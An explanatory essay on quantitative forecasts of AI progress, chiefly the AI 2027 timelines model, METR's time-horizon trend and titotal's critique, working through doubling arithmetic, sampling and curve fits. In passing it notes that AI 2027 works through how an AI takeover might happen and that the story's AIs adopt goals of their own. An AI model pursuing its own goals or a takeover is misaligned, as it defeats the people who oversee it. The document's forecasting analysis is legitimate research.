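# Whether quantitative scenario models can usefully forecast near-term AI progress

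## What is a quantitative scenario model of AI progress?

A quantitative scenario model of AI progress is a set of equations and estimated inputs that generates possible timelines of what AI systems will be able to do. Researchers run the equations many times with different inputs and count how often a milestone, such as an AI that can do all of a company's programming, arrives by a given year. The best-known example accompanied *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the story in April 2025, and by the group's own count almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Critics challenged the numbers behind the story, which started an ongoing debate over whether such models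 can usefully forecast the near term, meaning the next few months to about three years.

### The parts of a model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the technical supplement to AI 2027, uses two methods, and the simpler one has all the usual parts. It starts from a measured quantity, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The AI itself is usually faster, but the horizon is measured in human time. The same AI has a longer horizon at 50% than at 80%, so the success rate always needs stating. The forecast starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025.

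The next part of the model is a rule for how the horizon grows. Their central guess was that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability to the doubling time staying constant (exponential growth), 45% to it shrinking with each doubling (superexponential growth), and 10% to it lengthening.

The forecaster also has to decide which horizon corresponds to the milestone. The milestone here was the Superhuman Coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, thirty times faster, and with so little compute that 5% of the company's computing budget could run thirty copies per human engineer. Jurkovic judged that an 80% horizon of a month and a half would be enough, and that making the AI fast and efficient would take a few more months. Lifland required a horizon of ten years, to allow for the gap between METR's test tasks and real work.

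Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half of working time (about 250 hours) takes ten doublings. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, counting from March 2025, AI reaches the threshold in late 2028. But the authors thought the doubling time could plausibly be as short as 2.5 months or as long as nine, which would move the date to spring 2027 or autumn 2032.

Most of the other inputs are uncertain too, so a computer repeats the sum many times, each time drawing a new value for each input from the range the authors set. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of dates. Lifland's inputs gave a median of 2027, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2039. The median is earlier than the date from the simple sum because the full model also allows for faster growth over time, partly through AI's help with AI research.

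The spread in a model's forecasts reflects only the uncertainty that the modeller entered. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal found two inputs in the code with no range: the 15-minute starting point, and the 10% by which each doubling time shrank in the superexponential runs. The second is among the most influential numbers in the model, and Lifland gave it a range in a later version.

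Two other quantities appear often. The first, effective compute, is the computing power used to train an AI, multiplied by gains in software efficiency. If a company trains its next model with four times the computing power, using methods that need only half as much computing power for the same result, its effective compute rises eightfold. This measure is useful because it combines progress in hardware and ideas in a single number. But "the same result" has to mean the same score on some test, as AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges, so effective compute is only as well defined as the test.

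Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers. At 2x, an engineer does two days' work in one. Uplift is closer to what forecasters care about than time horizon is, because it concerns real jobs, but it is much harder to measure. In 2026 the AI Futures Project was weighing a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR itself thought was too low, against a survey of Anthropic's staff whose answers averaged 4x.

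### The main models

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report for the funder Open Philanthropy based its threshold on the human brain. She estimated how much effective compute it would take to train a comparable system, and when that much would be available. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, was about 2050. Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) kept the brain-based threshold and added a feedback loop, in which AI takes over a growing share of research tasks and so speeds progress toward the threshold. GATE, which the research institute Epoch AI released in 2025, combines a similar loop with a model of the wider economy. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's original settings give a date of 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything), and GATE's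 median inputs give 2034.

Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated from AI test results, which were plentiful enough by April 2025, instead of using the brain as a reference point. Their first method defined its threshold in terms of time horizons. Their second started with RE-Bench, a set of realistic engineering tasks from AI research. They estimated when AI would roughly match the best humans on it, then added the months needed to close each remaining gap between the benchmark and the actual job, such as handling very large codebases or working without ready-made tests.

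The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced both methods. It models three stages in which AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and then improves itself without needing human researchers. The main milestone for the first stage is the Automated Coder, which is reached when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its coding AI. At first the modellers set this threshold by time horizon alone; in the 2026 revision they added coding uplift and company revenue as alternatives. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's time-horizon paper, published a model that covers some of the same developments with fewer parts.

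### Trends, causes, stories and judgement

One kind of AI forecast extends a past trend without modelling its causes. METR found that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If that trend continues, AI agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of its text and RAND's researchers checked it.) Extrapolation works as long as the causes of the trend persist, but it can't predict when the trend will break.

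Models that include the causes of AI progress give those causes their own equations, so the projected rate of progress can change. It slows if companies can no longer add chips or staff at the old rate, and rises if AI starts doing the research. These models also require guessing more numbers. The AI Futures Project writes that only some of its inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

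A concrete story describes one path, with named actors and dated events. Eli Lifland, who wrote much of AI 2027, said on the AXRP podcast in August 2026 (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that people had discussed AI takeover in the abstract without working through how it might happen. He said a specific scenario gives readers something to build on or dispute.

A person can also forecast by judgement, weighing everything they know, including models, and then giving a probability. Researcher surveys and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool many such judgements.

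In practice, causal models also depend on judgement, first in the choice of inputs and again when forecasters adjust the output. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and because it left out possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept the median from his own inputs but widened the spread on both sides. These adjusted figures are their all-things-considered forecasts, and a number attributed to "the model" could be either an adjusted figure or the original output.

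### Why the AI 2027 story was not its authors' median

In the story, AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence about a year later. The authors generally expected events to move more slowly. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, was 2027 when the project began and 2028 by the time of publication. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more readable, reported this on launch day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander and other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four futures in five would be slower.

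AI 2027 kept its date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and, Alexander admitted, because it would be annoying to change. Lifland likewise told AXRP that shifting the story by a year or two meant a lot of rewriting. The timelines model came late in the project and mainly set out the authors' reasoning; they did not write the story from its output.

The most likely year for a milestone can fall well before the median date, because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could be decades away. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 12% and 2029 8%, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and there is a 70% chance that the milestone will not arrive by the end of 2027.

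The real forecasts had this shape. In every version of their model, Lifland and Jurkovic described 2027 as one of the most likely years for a Superhuman Coder to arrive. Professionals at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent estimates. The medians and 80% ranges for April 2025 were as follows.

| Forecaster | Time-horizon method | Benchmark-and-gaps method | All-things-considered |
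|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

A modeller can also get a date by setting every input to its middle value and running the model once, and this date sometimes differs a good deal from the median of all the runs. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains the differences between these dates. The group wrote it after several newspapers, including The Guardian, compared the old most likely year with the new model's middle-value run and reported the difference as a change of mind. The group's complaint is fair, but the title *AI 2027* invites the mistake, and the group concedes that it had not reported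 its old medians very prominently.

A scenario that follows a single path can also be unlikely overall even if each step is likely. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. An author who writes down the most likely outcome for each month will never include such an event, yet if the months are independent, the chance of at least one in two years is slightly more than 50%. Lifland and his coauthors tried to correct for this intuitively in AI 2027, and he now thinks they probably left the story too normal. But each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Lifland gave maybe a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs adopt in the story.

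AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes April 2027, just after the superhuman coder appears, as the last point in the story that comes close to "a robust prediction", since governments may consider extreme moves from then on. Given the medians above, "robust" makes sense only for the situation (a company with such an AI, weak security and a tightening race), not the month.

### What "useful" could mean

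In the plainest sense, a model is useful if its dates prove accurate, with ranges wide enough to include what happens but narrow enough to rule something out. Checking this takes some care because the dates are conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or AI companies, and no serious disruption of supplies. The AI Futures Project has since made explicit that its forecasts describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows AI down, the milestone will arrive later than forecast, but the model may still have been right about the technology.

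A model can also show how to revise beliefs as evidence arrives, because its assumptions are written down and can be updated with new measurements. Computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that his model with updated inputs gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats the date in Cotra's report as no longer plausible but credits her with foreseeing the AI boom and the importance of scale. Forecasts can also change because the modelling improves. When the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model, its date for full coding automation moved roughly three to five years later, and better modelling accounted for more of the change in the authors' views than new data did.

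In the remaining sense, a model is useful if it improves decisions, which it might do even if the dates it predicts are inaccurate. Sarma and colleagues point to defence planners, who prepare for a contingency because it is plausible and would be grave, without first agreeing on how probable it is. Accuracy alone may not help much, because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a proposed policy would raise or lower that chance.

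## How does a model turn a measured trend into a date?

The AI 2027 timelines model estimates when the Superhuman Coder will arrive in two ways. The first method, time-horizon extension, extends the trend in METR's time horizon until it reaches a threshold. The second, benchmarks and gaps, adds up the time needed to close the gaps between a benchmark and the real job. A reader can do most of the arithmetic by hand, which is the easiest way to find out which assumptions change the date.

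### Counting doublings

METR had already made a simpler forecast from the same data. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assumed that the 50% time horizon would keep doubling every seven months. The horizon would then reach one work month (167 hours) around mid-2029, or as early as 2027 on the faster trend of 2024 and 2025. They warned that their error bars left out most of the uncertainty, since the trend could change or fail to carry over to real work. They did not predict when AI would automate a whole job.

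To forecast a date, Lifland and Jurkovic needed a threshold, and they chose the stricter success rate of 80% rather than 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five is about 2.3 doublings, so if each doubling takes 4.5 months, the stricter standard moves the forecast date for any given threshold back by about ten months.

The 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise. Lifland and Jurkovic weighed METR's seven-month estimate, which rested on more data, against more recent estimates of 3.5 months for 2024 onward and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming problems from open-source projects. They then applied the 4.5 months to the whole future path.

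To set the threshold, Lifland first guessed that an AI could automate large coding projects once it could reliably do real tasks that take the best engineers six months. He then raised the figure to ten years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real ones and its human testers were less expert and knew less about the code. In one METR experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. Lifland's 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic noted that the human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes by METR's measure, so an AI might outdo people at many coding tasks well before its horizon reached ten years. His range ran from 16 hours to two years.

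These are lengths of working time, at 167 hours to the month and 2,000 to the year. The number of doublings, n, is the base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the starting horizon:

n = log₂(threshold ÷ 15 minutes)

From a starting horizon of 15 minutes, it takes ten doublings to reach Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half. Lifland's threshold of ten years, or 20,000 working hours, is 80,000 times the starting horizon and takes 16.3 doublings. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, but only about six more doublings away. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, AI reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 45 months and Lifland's after 73.

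### Shrinking doublings

In the superexponential runs, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6. If T is the length of the first doubling, the total time for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = T(1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

If T is 4.5 months, AI reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 29 months and Lifland's after 37. In the subexponential runs, each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. The table shows all three rules, with time counted from March 2025.

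| Doubling time | Threshold of 1.5 work months | Threshold of 10 work years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 45 months (December 2028) | 73 months (April 2031) | 28 months |
| 10% shorter each time | 29 months (August 2027) | 37 months (April 2028) | 8 months |
| 10% longer each time | 71 months (February 2031) | 168 months (March 2039) | 96 months |

Under the shrinking rule, the total never reaches T ÷ 0.1, which is 45 months, because 0.9ⁿ stays above zero however large n becomes. The first row shows the same number only because its threshold is ten doublings away. Reaching a threshold of 134,000 work years, thirty doublings from the start, would take 43 months. titotal rearranged the sum to give the horizon at any date. With these inputs, the horizon is about 38 hours after two years, five work years after three years, almost 7,000 work years after three and a half years,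 and infinite at 45 months.

The ceiling does not depend on the starting horizon either. As titotal pointed out, an AI that starts with a horizon of a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes still passes every threshold within the same 45 months if nothing else in the formula changes. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the algebra but objects to holding the rest of the formula fixed. The group argues that doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This is a reasonable answer about how to use the formula, but it leaves open whether real time horizons follow such a curve.

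The choice of curve largely determines how much the threshold for replacing an engineer affects the date. On AXRP, Lifland named the shape of the curve and the required threshold as the method's two biggest limitations, and said people disagree wildly about the threshold. His own range for it, one month to 1,200 years, spreads the date over 62 months if every doubling takes the same time, but over only 13 months if each doubling takes less time than the last.

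The date then depends mainly on T and the rate of shrinkage. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, the two thresholds are 36 and 51 months away and the ceiling rises to 90 months. At 10%, a first doubling of nine months, the top of the authors' range, also gives a ceiling of 90 months, while a first doubling of 2.5 months gives a ceiling of 25 months.

Lifland's allowance for the difference between METR's tests and real work has the same problem. Raising the threshold from six months to ten years adds 4.3 doublings. These take 19 months at a constant doubling time but less than five in the runs where the doubling time shrinks, because they come late, when each takes about a month. If real jobs are difficult in ways that longer test tasks don't capture, an allowance of five months looks small.

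Lifland and Jurkovic then added four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, based on past falls in the price of running AI. They subtracted 1.2 months because companies have new systems before the public does. Together, these adjustments move each date in the table about three months later. After that, the model moves the dates earlier to account for AI speeding up AI research.

### Benchmarks and gaps

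Lifland put significantly more weight on method two because it estimates each difference between tests and real work separately, instead of raising the threshold to account for them all. The method has three stages.

The first stage ends when AI saturates RE-Bench, meaning it scores about as well as the best human would. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the benchmark's seven tasks and set saturation at a score of 1.5. The median person scored 0.66 in eight hours, and the best AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assumed scores would level off at around 2.0, and got a date in 2026.

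They had to assume the upper limit because it is hard to estimate where an S-curve will flatten from scores on its rising part. When titotal fitted the limit to the data instead, the best fit had AI already close to it. With a limit of 1.4, AI would never reach saturation. The simulation used date ranges that the forecasters chose by judgement, not the fitted date. Lifland and FutureSearch entered September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic entered August 2025 to November 2026. AI Futures Project defends setting the limit by judgement but basically agrees that the RE-Bench stage had no point. It attributes the stage largely to time pressure and left it out of the next model.

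The second stage is a shorter version of method one. Lifland estimated that an AI that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% horizon of about 2.5 hours, measured against top experts. The target was about 90 hours, roughly the low end of what a difficult coding project takes. Reaching it requires about five doublings. The forecasters' middle estimate for the doubling time by then was three months, so the stage would take about 15 months. Simulations that varied every input gave medians of 18 months for Lifland and 16 for Jurkovic.

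At the end of this stage the AI can complete long projects, but only with clear instructions, automatic tests and files totalling no more than about 20,000 lines of code. The third stage removes these restrictions. The AI must first handle files totalling more than 500,000 lines, then work from a vague description without tests, then manage several connected projects, then do the work of a leading AI company, and finally do it all fast and cheaply enough. Each milestone includes the earlier ones, so the AI has to pass them in order and the forecasters could add the times together. The table gives the forecasters' median for each milestone, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

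| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time horizon | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised company work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

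FutureSearch expected the time-horizon stage to go faster than the other two forecasters did, and nearly everything after it to go much more slowly. Schwarz gives the company's reasons in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*. The largest disagreement was about feedback. AI companies train their systems on work that a person or a program can check. Schwarz finds it hard to imagine developers producing training examples for a task that takes a person six months, or checking the results, in much less than six months. Lifland thought that an AI able to finish long projects would already have dealt with many vague sub-tasks, so most of the skill would carry over. He also admitted that progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on real work was smaller than he would have expected.

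Schwarz argued that a 20,000-line change to a large codebase is a different kind of problem from a small change and might need artificial training data that nobody yet knows how to make. FutureSearch expected the price of AI output to fall about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI had measured a fiftyfold annual fall. The allowance for "anything else" mostly covered the difficulty of getting many AI agents to set priorities and communicate.

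Lifland's figure for the feedback gap shows how uncertain these numbers are. He estimated that AIs would need 1 to 18 more months to do as well on RE-Bench without automatic scoring. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because scoring is only part of the feedback that real work lacks, and then by 10% to 50%, because the earlier stages would have closed much of the gap. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and thought the result seemed roughly right. Critics can inspect his reasoning and replace any step in it, but the table's decimal places suggest a precision that the estimates don't have. As titotal observed, there was no good way to validate guesses about systems that did not yet exist.

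### Sampling the inputs

For most inputs, the computer draws each run's value from a lognormal distribution fitted to the forecaster's 80% range. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve, so the quantity is always positive and is as likely to be more than double its median as less than half of it. The median is the square root of the two ends of the range multiplied together. Lifland's range of 0.8 to 45 months has a median of six months, the figure in the table, and an average of about 21 months, because a few draws are very long.

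Because of these long draws, the median of the summed gaps is higher than the sum of their medians. Suppose two gaps each have an equal chance of taking 3, 6 or 12 months. Each has a median of 6, so the medians sum to 12. But the nine equally likely totals are 6, 9, 9, 12, 15, 15, 18, 18 and 24, and their median is 15. A gap can be at most three months shorter than its median but six months longer, so a short gap rarely offsets a long one. With seven gaps and much wider ranges the effect can be larger, so the sums in the bottom row of the table are too low as medians for the whole chain.

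The authors also assumed that the gaps were correlated, with a coefficient of 0.7, so if one turns out to be hard, the others probably will too. Correlation brings the median of the sum back toward the sum of the medians. In the example, two gaps that always matched would give a median of exactly 12. Correlation also makes very early and very late dates more common.

Method one has a small effect in the opposite direction. It multiplies a doubling time by a number of doublings. Lifland's range for the threshold corresponds to 9.4 doublings at the bottom, 16.3 in the middle and 23.2 at the top. These values are equally spaced, but a drop from 16.3 to 9.4 cuts the total by 42%, while a drop from 23.2 to 16.3 cuts it by 30%. Low draws therefore have a larger proportional effect, and the median of the product falls slightly below the product of the medians. AI Futures Project checked this and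 found that it made little difference to the date.

Before each run of method one, the computer also randomly selects the shape of the curve: doubling times can stay constant, shrink or lengthen, with probabilities the forecaster sets. Jurkovic's were 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively. The published median pools the runs from all three groups, so a forecaster can move it by changing only these probabilities.

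### The published dates

In method one, Lifland and Jurkovic both got a median of 2027, even though their thresholds were 80 times apart. This is partly because the extra doublings needed to reach a higher threshold add little time in runs where doubling times shrink. They add more time in the slower runs, so Lifland's 80% range ended six years after Jurkovic's. Two forecasters who agree on the median may still disagree a good deal about what it takes to automate the job.

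Under method two, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to December 2028, and his most likely year from 2026 to 2027. Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch used the same milestones and much the same method, so the five-year difference between Jurkovic's median and FutureSearch's comes almost entirely from their judgements about the inputs, above all the gaps.

Lifland revised both methods in May 2025. His median moved 18 months later in method one, to February 2029, and 15 months later in method two, to March 2030. The largest change was to the equations for AI's effect on research. He also stopped fixing the curve at the start of each run and let the chance of shrinking doubling times rise as the horizon lengthened, which added five months to method one's median. Replacing the fixed 10% shrinkage with a range of values added only one month to the median in either method.

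## Can past data show which curve is right, and how long it will last?

The date for Lifland's threshold shifts by three years depending on whether doubling times stay constant or shrink. In June 2025 titotal argued that METR's measurements could not settle which rule is right. The record then had 11 data points, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and curves that diverge widely in later years pass close to all of them.

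### Eleven data points

titotal fitted two curves to the 80% horizons, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the shrinking-doublings curve from AI 2027, without the model's allowance for AI speeding up research. Its best fit starts from a horizon of 9.5 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and each later doubling 8.4% shorter than the one before. The other, which titotal named "quadexp", starts from the same 9.5 minutes but speeds up more gently. After t years, the number of doublings is

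n = 2.17t + 0.1t²

Both curves are superexponential, and titotal found a negligible difference in how well they fit the past data. But the shrinking-doublings curve reaches an infinite horizon after 4.6 years, just before 2030, when the quadexp curve's horizon is only a few months.

The curves are close at first. One year after the starting point in spring 2025, they are at 66 and 46 minutes, a gap that one noisy measurement could hide. After two years they are at 14.5 hours and 4.2 hours, and after three, at four work months and 27 hours, a 25-fold difference. The choice of curve therefore hardly affects a forecast of the next few months, but greatly affects the three-year forecasts that AI 2027 needed.

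More complicated models make the problem worse. titotal counted nine adjustable parameters in the full version of the time-horizon method, against 11 data points. Lifland and Jurkovic set most of these parameters by judgement instead of fitting them, which avoids overfitting but means the data has little influence on the result.

The choice of data points matters too. A graph on the AI 2027 website left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because the team thought these models' time horizons were too short to be meaningful. titotal asked why GPT-3's two seconds should be meaningless when GPT-3.5's eight seconds were not, and pointed out that the curve looked worse with those points restored. AI Futures Project replied that the earliest models' scores come from a set of very short tasks that differ in kind from the rest. That is a fair reason for caution about those scores, but the earliest points have a large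 effect on how much a fitted curve bends.

To show how much curves can differ and still fit the data, titotal drew six, each with a plausible argument for it, and endorsed none of them. The dates below are when each curve reaches an 80% horizon of a month and a half (Jurkovic's threshold) and ten years (Lifland's).

| Curve | Argument for it | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
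| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, and the earliest data don't count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential | Jurkovic's middle inputs are right, including AI's help with research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| New normal | The faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continues at a constant rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth keeps speeding up gently, as it has since 2019 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
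| METR's trend | The average growth rate since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique, and wrote that it would have fit in on the group's own blog. So neither side thinks the data determine which curve is right, but they disagree about whether anything else does.

### Why doublings might get shorter

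AI Futures Project relies mainly on two arguments about what time horizons must eventually do, and treats the shape of past data as weak evidence. It now thinks its original 45% weight on superexponential growth was too low.

The first argument starts from a hypothetical AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. It would succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length, which means its 80% horizon would have no upper limit. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate is finite on every date, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth must become faster than exponential at some point before then. METR made the same argument in its original time-horizon paper.

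The argument doesn't show when doublings will start to need less effective compute. Growth could stay exponential until horizons are several years long and then accelerate sharply. AI Futures Project considers this conceivable but guesses that the change will be more gradual. Even once doublings need less effective compute, they could happen without taking less time if companies add effective compute more slowly.

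Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of task length. titotal finds an infinite horizon hard to take seriously, and asks readers to imagine a task that would take an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years. If length means intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps, there is always a harder task, so an infinite horizon makes little sense. AI Futures Project defines length as the time people take, so an infinite horizon requires only that the AI can do any task people can do, however long it takes them.

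METR times people on its tasks, so the human-relative definition is closer to its method. But AI Futures Project adds two conditions that METR does not: the AI must finish as quickly as a typical company engineer, and it must use no more than a proportionate share of the available compute. The group expects the existing data to be roughly consistent with these conditions. But as horizons grow, the horizon used in its argument could diverge from the one METR measures.

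Even an AI with better long-term planning than people might have a finite horizon. The AI Futures Project considers three possibilities. The AI's success rate could rise with task length, because longer tasks give it more time. It could fall but level off above 80%. Or it could drop below 80% on extremely long tasks, which would make the horizon finite, though enormous. The group thinks this last case is substantially less likely than the others, but not negligible.

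Lifland supports this with a thought experiment about human coders who work 100 times faster than normal, so they can make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, above the 80% threshold. The argument works only if the attempts are independent and the coders can tell which one succeeded. Both assumptions are doubtful for long projects, where the same person tends to repeat the same mistake and judging the result is often hard.

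The second argument is that long tasks depend more on planning and correcting mistakes, while tasks of a minute or two depend more on a particular piece of knowledge. On a project that lasts months, a person repeatedly divides the work into parts, tries one, notices what went wrong and revises the plan. An AI that gets better at this improves at many long tasks at once, so AI Futures Project expects the step from 1,000 to 2,000 years to need less extra effective compute than the step from one minute to two.

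titotal expects the opposite, because AI systems learn from examples and there are many more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones. An amateur can get through a week's programming by following tutorials, but a job that takes a year usually needs someone with years of experience. Both accounts could be partly right: long tasks may share more skills and also be harder to train on.

Lifland checked his formula against his own intuitions by estimating how hard doublings are at different task lengths, without looking at what the estimates implied for the model. They implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the one before when he compared tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and about 30% easier when he compared weeks with years. By his judgement, then, a fixed 10% is too aggressive for short tasks and too cautious for long ones. He tried other formulas but found none that was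 better and comparably simple, so he kept this one for the group's next model, with a middle estimate of 8%.

He expects the shrinkage to become substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. The longest 50% horizon that METR had measured on public models by November 2026 was 27 hours, less than one working week. Measurements have not yet reached the range where his prediction is clearest, so they can't confirm or refute his argument.

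Lifland withdrew one supporting argument for superexponential growth. He and Jurkovic had based it on companies shortening the wait between finishing a model and releasing it, from a rumoured seven months for GPT-4 to about one month for xAI's Grok 3. titotal showed that the shorter wait is evidence against superexponential growth, because if the early models were finished long before their release and the later ones just before it, capabilities grew more slowly than the release dates suggest.

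### Which curves survived

The six curves describe 80% horizons, so only 80% measurements can test them directly. METR's figure was 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*) and 27 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that November (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). In spring 2026, the figure jumped to about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview (Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*).

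The table compares the last two of these with three of the curves. The dates titotal gives for the new-normal curve imply a doubling time of about three months.

| 80% horizon | November 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend | 33 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Quadexp | 27 minutes | 53 minutes |
| New normal | 1.6 hours | 5 hours |
| Measured | 27 minutes | About 4 hours |

In November 2025 the two slower curves looked right and the "new normal" curve looked much too fast. By April 2026 the positions had reversed, though METR had changed its tasks in between, which may account for some of the change. On METR's trend, the 80% horizon would not have reached four hours until July 2027.

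Measured horizons rule out the hyperexponential and AI 2027 curves, which both put the 80% horizon at about 250 working hours by the middle of 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, and 80% horizons are shorter still. Unreleased models are further ahead, but a ninefold gap takes nearly a year to close even at the current pace. The excluded AI 2027 curve is the path from Jurkovic's middle inputs, and the full AI 2027 model also included many slower runs.

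Progress since March 2025 has been faster than METR's trend and quadexp predicted. Their dates, from 2029 to 2035, could still prove right if growth slows, but progress would then have followed a different curve from either.

That leaves new normal and last gasp, which follow almost the same path until horizons get close to last gasp's ceiling of 10 hours. Mythos doesn't rule out last gasp, because the ceiling applies to the 80% horizon, which was about four hours. The 16 hours that Marcus gives in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is the 50% horizon. titotal also chose the 10-hour ceiling arbitrarily, and the same argument could be made for a ceiling of 100 hours. More than a year of new data has narrowed down the recent growth rate, but the two curves that fit it best give forecasts of mid-2027 and never.

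Converting between 50% and 80% horizons doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio between them varies from model to model. GPT-5's 50% horizon was two hours and 17 minutes, between five and six times its 80% horizon. The ratio was almost eleven for Opus 4.5 and about four for Mythos.

### The measured doubling time

METR's seven-month doubling time dates from March 2025. In January 2026, METR released a revised set of tasks and new estimates for 14 models. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for 50% horizons over three periods.

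| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR increased its number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 then fell by a fifth, although the AI systems had not changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time for the whole period barely changed, partly because METR could not retest the oldest models and reused their old scores. METR concluded that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend.

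The choice of starting year has a larger effect. On the revised tasks, a trend fitted to data from 2019 onward has a doubling time more than twice as long as one fitted to data from 2024 onward. Over three years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 35, while doubling every three months multiplies it by 4,096.

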